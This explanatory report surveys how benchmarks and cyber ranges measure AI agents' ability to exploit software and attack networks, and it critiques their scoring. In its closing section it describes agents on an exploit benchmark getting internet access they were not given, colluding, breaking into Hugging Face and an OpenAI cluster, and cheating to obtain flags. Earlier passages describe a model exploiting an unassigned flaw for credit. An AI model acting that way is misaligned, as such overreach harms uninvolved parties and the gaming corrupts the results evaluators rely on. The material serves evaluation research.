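Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, wanted to know how far agents get beyond a crash. They collected 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the repair that the developers made. It can then demonstrate up to 16 capabilities, which fall into five tiers:

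- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the flaw
- reading or changing memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws
- reading or changing memory outside the sandbox
- taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice

A program checks each capability, using new random values every time, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each, and counted everything it achieved in any of them. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which four of their nine models reached each stage:

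| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Memory inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, just 1.3 points below Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits.

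The scaffold affected the results too. When Lee and Brumley added reminders to submit work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, and about three times as many of its runs ended early because of service errors.

### A perfect score on ExploitBench

OpenAI gave each model five attempts per flaw. If the model ran its own code in any attempt, it received full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its credit was the number of different capabilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. The final score was the average over all 41 flaws.

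Partial credit can raise this score well above the share of flaws a model fully exploits. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives Mythos Preview a score of 69% on ExploitBench. Its 18 complete successes in Lee and Brumley's tests would contribute 44 points, so a large part of the 69% probably came from exploits it didn't finish.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score requires full credit on every flaw, so Astra must have run its own code in at least one of its five attempts at each. It could still have failed many individual attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 100% across all 41 flaws about 27% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain Astra's result, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI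 tested.

### Memorised answers

OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated this score. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or solutions in training. On ExploitBench, the agent is given the repair, so it gains little from remembering that a flaw exists, but it could gain a lot from remembering a published exploit. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also argues that success on benchmarks built on known flaws can mix recall with reasoning and adaptation.

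OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) responds to the contamination concern with a new test, which OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised exploits for these flaws cannot explain Astra's lead, because the flaws were disclosed after its training data ended. Part of the gap came from the 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% in a comparison that ran into fewer limits.

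Memory may not account for all of the 61-point gap between Astra's perfect score on the old test and its 39.0% on the new one. The new test also requires attacks on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code. The scoring seems to differ as well. With 20 flaws, a score that counted only whether any attempt on each flaw succeeded would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% looks like an average over repeated attempts. If so, the new result is closer to pass@1, while the old one is closer to pass@5.

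Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges, and all but one of the flaws in them were publicly unknown. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. These results are better evidence of a real improvement than the ExploitBench scores, because the solutions are very unlikely to have been in the training data.

Models can saturate a benchmark even when its tasks are private. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, using 19 programs that its designers developed privately. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

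Capture-the-flag tests seem to be harder when their solutions are unpublished. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) used 30 challenges with no public solutions, and the best agents, including Claude Code, solved 19 (63%). That is well below the perfect scores on Cybench, but differences in models, scaffolds and challenge difficulty could also explain the gap.

Contamination is common in security research with language models. In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine methodological pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers covered subjects such as finding and repairing flaws in code and the security of the models themselves, so the result is not specific to research on hacking agents.

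The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact version of the model, which fully or partly affected 62 of the 72 papers. Incomplete reporting is therefore a large part of why every paper had at least one pitfall. It makes a result hard to reproduce but not necessarily wrong. Data leakage, which includes contamination, was present, partly present or likely in 47 papers. The reviewers marked it only as likely in 27 of these, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that Evertz and colleagues identified.

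To measure the effect of leakage, the researchers trained a model to detect vulnerable code and added some of the test data to its training data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Testers of a commercial model usually don't know how much test data leaked into its training, so they cannot simply subtract a correction from its score.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

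In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives an agent a real system, such as a phone, a database or an image-processing service, with a fixed starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file. The designers don't plant flaws, set a route or tell the agent which weakness to use, and on up-to-date software they may not know of one themselves. A hidden flag appears only if the agent achieves the goal. This partly answers Luo and colleagues' objection that retrieving a flag differs from a real attacker's aim, though how well it does so depends on where the designers put the flag.

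Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be from factors such as the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the software. After the runs, it compares these predictions with the results. The challenges change over time as vendors repair flaws and researchers publish new ones, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

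In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved greatly, but the difficulty labels don't match the results well. Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from easy to hard. The labels may be poor predictions of what agents find difficult, or the mix of systems may differ between difficulty levels. Astra's 39% on hard challenges is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on other targets that experts consider hard.

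Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts did, in separate tests where Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. Astra first compromised a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. These results don't contradict Irregular's, because the targets and conditions differed, and Irregular's tests ran without public internet access. Reports of a failure on a hardened target should therefore include the time and resources the agent had.

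Irregular also tested both models on CyScenarioBench, which has ten long scenarios that require an agent to plan an attack, carry it out in several stages and recover from setbacks. The average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. Sol solved six scenarios at least once, and Astra solved nine. If each scenario had the same number of runs, Astra failed in about 34% of its runs on those nine.

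The Atomic Challenges are 22 shorter tasks in three categories. Astra succeeded in every run at network attacks and exploiting flaws, but it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. An overall score would not have shown this lack of progress on evasion.

### Would the score show which route the agent took?

Most of these benchmarks reward the result, whichever way the agent achieved it:

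| Benchmark | What the agent can choose | What the score reveals about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Any way to get the flag, though a challenge may have only one intended solution | Nothing |
| AutoPenBench | Often little, because of the hints | Which milestones the agent passed |
| CVE-Bench | Some of the method, for a given target and goal | Nothing beyond the outcome |
| CyberGym | How to trigger a described flaw | That the agent triggered it |
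| ExploitBench | How to exploit a given flaw | How far the agent got, but not always which flaw it used |
| FrontierCyber | Everything after the starting position | Nothing in the pass mark, but reviewers examine the route separately |

An unintended solution meets the scoring rule in a way the designers did not plan. In Koyalwar's study, for example, an exposed credential gave an agent the flag. On ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw and used it to run its own code. Astra still earned full credit, although the task was meant to test the first flaw. On the newer set, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

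An agent's success through a flaw other than the assigned one is still a fair sign of what the agent can do, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw the benchmark's designers had in mind. But it would be misleading to record that success as evidence that the assigned flaw is exploitable.

ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, applies the stricter rule. The agent must run code on the target and retrieve a flag, and a second agent must judge that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4% under this rule and Sol 30.3%. These scores are lower than those on ExploitBench, but the difference doesn't measure how many successes the rule excluded, because ExploitGym also has different tasks and gives no partial credit.

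Lee and Brumley avoided using a language model as a judge because it can introduce bias and errors. Their fixed checks make it much harder for an agent to fake a capability, but as the recalled flaw shows, the check for running code can miss when an agent changes route. A language model judge that reads the whole run might detect the change, but it would also make some wrong decisions.

OpenAI combined the two approaches on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, after deciding that the public scoring program did not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough. A second agent reviews the run and checks whether repairing the intended part of the code stops the attack. If the attack still works, it probably relied on something else.

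## How far do agents get in simulated networks, and by which routes?

Most of these benchmarks give an agent one program or one server to attack. An intruder in a company's network usually has to get through several machines, and may need something from one to enter the next. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or agents can practise such attacks without harming anyone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on both single challenges and simulated networks, called ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges but completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in only three of ten runs. AISI points out that even the hardest challenges test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across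 several machines and can take experts days or weeks.

Length alone makes an attack harder, because small chances of failure add up over many steps. Agents can retry a failed step, but in a long attack they also have to remember what they found hours earlier and decide which machine to attack next. Short challenges hardly test either skill.

### Counting steps along a planned route

AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, contains a route of weaknesses planted for the agent to find. The route has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it. Because the designers know these steps in advance, they can score each run by how many it completes, even when no run finishes.

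AISI credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for its first study. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* also offers clients custom scenarios for evaluating "specific attack paths".

A step score measures progress along the designers' route, which may not be the agent's. In the example network from the first section, machine A connects directly to Target, while B leads to C and C leads to Target. Suppose the designers planned only for the long route and gave one point each for entering B, C and Target. An agent that went through A would reach Target with one point out of three. An agent that stopped after entering A would score zero, while one that stopped after entering B would score one, although B is further from Target. The designers could give full marks to any run that reaches Target, but unfinished runs have no equally simple correction.

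Steps also differ in difficulty. In AISI's first study of the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, or 43% of the 14 hours for the whole attack. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. The human times are rough, and in April AISI put the whole attack at 20 hours.

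### Larger token budgets

The study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI varied the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process in a run. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This took no special skill from the person running the agent, only the money for a longer run. AISI describes the relationship as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

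$$\text{steps} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, so $b$, the number of steps gained per tenfold increase in tokens, is about 6. Doubling the budget would add about two steps, because $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times its 100 million token budget to average all 32 steps, but the trend might not continue, since the later steps seem to be harder.

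A test with a small token budget can therefore underrate an agent. If a network's owner stops every test run at 10 million tokens, an attacker who runs the same model for 100 million tokens will probably get further.

Results also varied between runs. Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the seven models, at about 16 steps, but the best single run of any model reached 22. AISI plotted the range between each model's lowest and highest results at every budget. The width of this range depends partly on the number of runs. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. Five runs are less likely than 15 to include an unusually good or bad one, so the range could narrow beyond 10 million tokens even if the model had become no more consistent.

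On the second range, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

### The first complete attacks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished three of ten runs (a 95% interval of 11% to 60%) and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three finished runs each completed 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 on the same budget and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps therefore came from the three runs it finished.

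Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range, Cooling Tower. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Any test with steps in a fixed order has this problem, because an agent that fails early can't show whether it could complete the later steps. PentestEval avoided this by giving the model an expert's answer to each previous stage.

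A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Token budget per run | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
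|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as three against six about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The result on The Last Ones alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before.

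The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

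### Does it help to know the route?

If finding the route is the main difficulty, an agent should do much better with a map. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built a public set of ranges that can test this. They objected that earlier tests of movement inside a network used either small networks with fixed attack paths or ranges that other researchers could not use, such as The Last Ones.

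The first part of the benchmark contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The second contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. There, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to take over more of the network. Many services have no flaw. The agent also cannot reach every machine directly, so it has to work out which machines lead to others.

Each part has three levels of help:

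| Level | Web applications | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also the layout of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws and hints |

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, these rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

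Help in finding the flaws doubled the agent's success rate on web applications, but it still failed on two thirds of them. On the networks, it failed on more than half the tasks even with hints. Finding the way in was therefore only part of the difficulty. The network result is hard to attribute to route choice alone, because the fullest hints include specific flaws as well as the map. Comparing levels 0 and 1 would better isolate the value of the map.

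Liu and colleagues call their main measure "Pass@3 (Avg.)", which could easily mislead. It seems to be the average success rate over three runs, which estimates pass@1, rather than the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds. The 16.1% result fits this reading, because it matches 53 successes in 330 attempts but doesn't match any whole number of the 110 tasks. A real pass@3 would be higher unless every run solved the same tasks, and they report that results were unstable between runs.

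The agents also found real flaws that the benchmark didn't list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

Some of the networks include honeypots, antivirus software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. A score that counts only captured machines would not reflect this, even though a warning could end the attack in a real network.

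### Following an expert's plan

Another way to test the value of a route is to give the agent a complete plan. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running an agent in a simulated Windows company network: working fully autonomously, writing its own plan first, and following a plan written by experts.

The two scenarios had nine and ten steps. In each, the agent started inside the network and had to reach a protected file. Completion rates were highest with the expert plans, but failures remained frequent in all three modes, mostly because of badly formed commands, unstable test machines and mistakes in handling login details. This agrees with the PentestEval experiment, in which expert decisions raised the success rate but a third of the runs still failed.

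The scoring may favour the expert plans. Mamun and colleagues define each scenario as an ordered list of tasks and award points for each completed task. One task is to obtain a particular tool. An agent that reached the file without the tool would miss the point for that task, while an agent following the experts' plan would be told to get the tool. In the shorter scenario, two of the nine tasks come after the agent has read the file, so an agent can achieve the main goal without completing the list.

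The language model carrying out the attack also judged whether each task was complete, so a weaker attacker had a weaker judge. Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict by hand in the runs that used expert plans, but not in the other runs, so they would not have noticed if the judge was too strict or too generous with unfamiliar routes. They call their findings preliminary, and the size of the advantage from expert plans remains uncertain.

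### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planned route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The designers considered how an attacker might approach the network and followed many standard defensive practices.

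In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI aimed to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Nobody could be sure beforehand that a route existed. Evaluators can record whether a run in such a network succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. But because there is no ready-made list of steps, they can score partial progress only if they identify milestones that any route would have to pass.

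AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, but a typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also criticises coverage that compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, because building a network and breaking into one are different tasks.

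The result surprised AISI, which had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI calls it a rapid advance since April. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but even that would be a large improvement over the results on The Last Ones, an easier network. The consistency may not carry over to other targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but in Irregular's long attack scenarios it probably failed in about a third of its runs, even on scenarios it solved at least once.

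AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures don't establish that the network was beyond its abilities.

### A head start and no defenders

Because of a configuration mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker already inside the network. The Zero Energy results are therefore good evidence that the Astra models can move through a well-configured network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

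More runs would not have corrected this, because a configuration mistake is part of the target and affects every run in the same way. If all 23 successful attacks depended on the extra access, they could all have failed on a correctly configured copy. AISI plans to separate the two abilities in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. They clearly support the part about devising a new attack, but an agent that starts with unintended internal access has not carried out the whole attack.

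Thesis9 describes several other limits:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't apply to the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The test therefore couldn't measure whether an agent would escape notice or keep its access once someone was looking for it.
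- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

Some of these made the attack easier and others made it harder. A small network takes less time to search, but it contains fewer mistakes to exploit. Without real users, an agent cannot trick an employee or find a password that someone left in a message. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. That is reasonable for networks like this one, but an agent that succeeds every time here could still fail on a closely watched network.

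### An open-weight model on the newer ranges

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its weights are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Claude Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June.

Doing Life, the easiest of the three, is a small company network with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, Doing Life Advanced. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

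Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as released, and Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But three successes against two, in ten runs each, don't show that the models are equally good, because one could easily be twice as likely to succeed as the other.

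Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42 and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. If the $42 covers only the successful run, and failed runs cost as much, then at a 30% success rate each success on Doing Life would cost about $140 on average.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The new result fits that estimate, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. An open model helps someone testing a network because its weights won't change between tests, whereas a company can update or withdraw a closed model. An attacker can also keep using an open model, and can remove any safeguards.

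### Did every successful run take the same route?

GPT-6.2 Astra had the same outcome in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, but it could have taken the same route each time or different ones. AISI writes that the models found "attack paths that we did not intentionally place". This describes 23 successful runs by two models, so each model could still have used a single path throughout.

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took about a third of the median time, so the runs cannot have been identical throughout. But the agent may have searched for longer in some runs and then broken through at the same point. The costs add little because they mostly reflect how long each run lasted. The fastest run and the two medians all work out at roughly $10 an hour.

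Route consistency needs its own measure. If an agent takes route $i$ in a fraction $q_i$ of its successful runs, the chance that two of those runs, chosen at random, took the same route is

$$\sum_i q_i^2$$

In the example network, an agent that always goes through A scores 1. An agent that goes through A half the time and through B and C the other half scores 0.5.

The score depends on how finely the evaluator divides routes. Almost no two runs match if every command counts, as Erdem's 98 "strategies" in 100 runs showed, while all successful runs match if only the final machine counts. A useful middle level for a defender is the order in which the agent gained control of machines and the type of weakness it used for each. At this level, the newer PentestGPT's six runs on the machine Bob would have the same foothold but differ after it.

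On The Last Ones, successive models went from never finishing to finishing in three runs out of ten, and then six. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and three other models never did. Zero Energy may have one hard obstacle that the Astra models can always overcome and the others can't, in which case the successful routes would all pass through the same point. The Astra models could equally be strong enough to find some way through every time, whatever the route. Both explanations fit the success rates, so only records of the individual runs can tell them apart.

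Even if all twelve runs did take the same route, the agent might sometimes take another. If it takes a second route in one run out of ten, twelve runs would miss that route $0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$ of the time. A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Repeated failures are just as ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol may have searched widely and missed the way in, in which case more runs might eventually succeed. Or it may have tried the same unworkable route every time, and then more runs would probably all fail too, even if a second route was open.

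## What have agents done on live systems and outside their tests?

AISI planted no attack route in Zero Energy, but the network's designers still chose every machine in it. A working network, which nobody designed as a test, accumulates old devices and forgotten settings. People need it for their jobs, and an attack on it can do real damage, so published results from such networks are much rarer than benchmark scores.

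### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and people on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000, an ordinary student's access rights and up to ten hours to look for flaws.

Lin and colleagues also built an agent called ARTEMIS. A supervising model sends other model instances to investigate promising targets, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran two versions, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other using several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran once for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

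Every valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. If $D$ is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and $E$ the difficulty of exploiting it, a tester who exploited the flaw received $D + E$ for complexity. A tester who only confirmed that the flaw existed received $D - 0.2E$. The table shows the top four of the 15 ranked testers and the remaining agents:

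| Place | Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
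| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while surveying the network.

The ranking depends on the scoring. On severity alone, Professional 4 would come first and Professional 1 fourth. ARTEMIS with several models would still be second, and it is third by number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend on one choice of weights. But each version ran only once, so it's unclear whether the result would repeat. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to the strength of the models, but chance could account for some of it.

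The ARTEMIS paper also compares the agent's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session or the university IT employee who monitored the network.

ARTEMIS made far more false reports than the professionals. Across both versions, 7 of its 22 findings were false or duplicates, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, it reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

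The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical interface, a type of interface that ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS took over an old management server that no professional got into. They could do this because ARTEMIS doesn't use a browser, and modern browsers wouldn't load the server's page. Even the most productive professionals reported 13 flaws each, about a quarter of the 49 different flaws the group found.

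Lin and colleagues then tested the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on four flaws it had missed. They gave it five levels of hints for each flaw, with one attempt of up to two hours at each level. ARTEMIS succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts with the three strongest levels and in 1 of 8 with the two weakest. It found every flaw at least once, so they conclude that its main difficulty is recognising a flaw rather than exploiting it.

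Koyalwar found the opposite in web challenges, where most of the agents that failed had already identified the right flaw. The targets may explain the difference, because a real machine can have several minor flaws besides the serious one, and ARTEMIS tended to report a minor flaw and move on. ARTEMIS also made only one attempt at each hint level, which is very little evidence. For one of the four flaws, it succeeded when it had only the machine's address but failed with the fullest hints.

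The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore measures what testers could find, but provides little evidence about whether a defender would have stopped them. The models are also old, so the ranking is a poor guide to how current agents compare with people.

### AISI's search of its own cloud system

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which AISI used newer models on its own research platform. The target was a staging copy with the same defences as the working system but no real data or users. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data.

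The staff tried three methods. They gave a coding agent the platform's source code to review, let an autonomous agent probe the running system, and had a security researcher work with a model and approve each of its actions. The code review took the least work to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than the model had claimed, or impossible to exploit in practice. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that the code review became the most labour-intensive method.

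Both of the other methods found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model use, not counting staff time. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

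AISI fixed the flaws it found, so the exercise was worth doing whatever the agents' success rate. But AISI doesn't report how many runs the agents made or how many of those runs found the five-step route. Without those numbers, it would be hard to interpret a failure if AISI ran the same agent again after the repair.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In these two exercises, the agents attacked systems whose owners had agreed to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. Each agent was working on ExploitGym, which required it to exploit a given program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access and intended them to work separately, but they gained access, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

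The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part. OpenAI began these runs on 7 July and noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July.

Two staff members of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR took no payment, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the period under review.

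Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they spent more effort.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Most of them had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this at the time, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

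This also means the score would have counted a cheating agent's flag as a success, even though the agent had never exploited the assigned program. The later ExploitGym result for GPT-6 Astra came from a version of the test that checked how the agent got the flag. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Anthropic's four incidents

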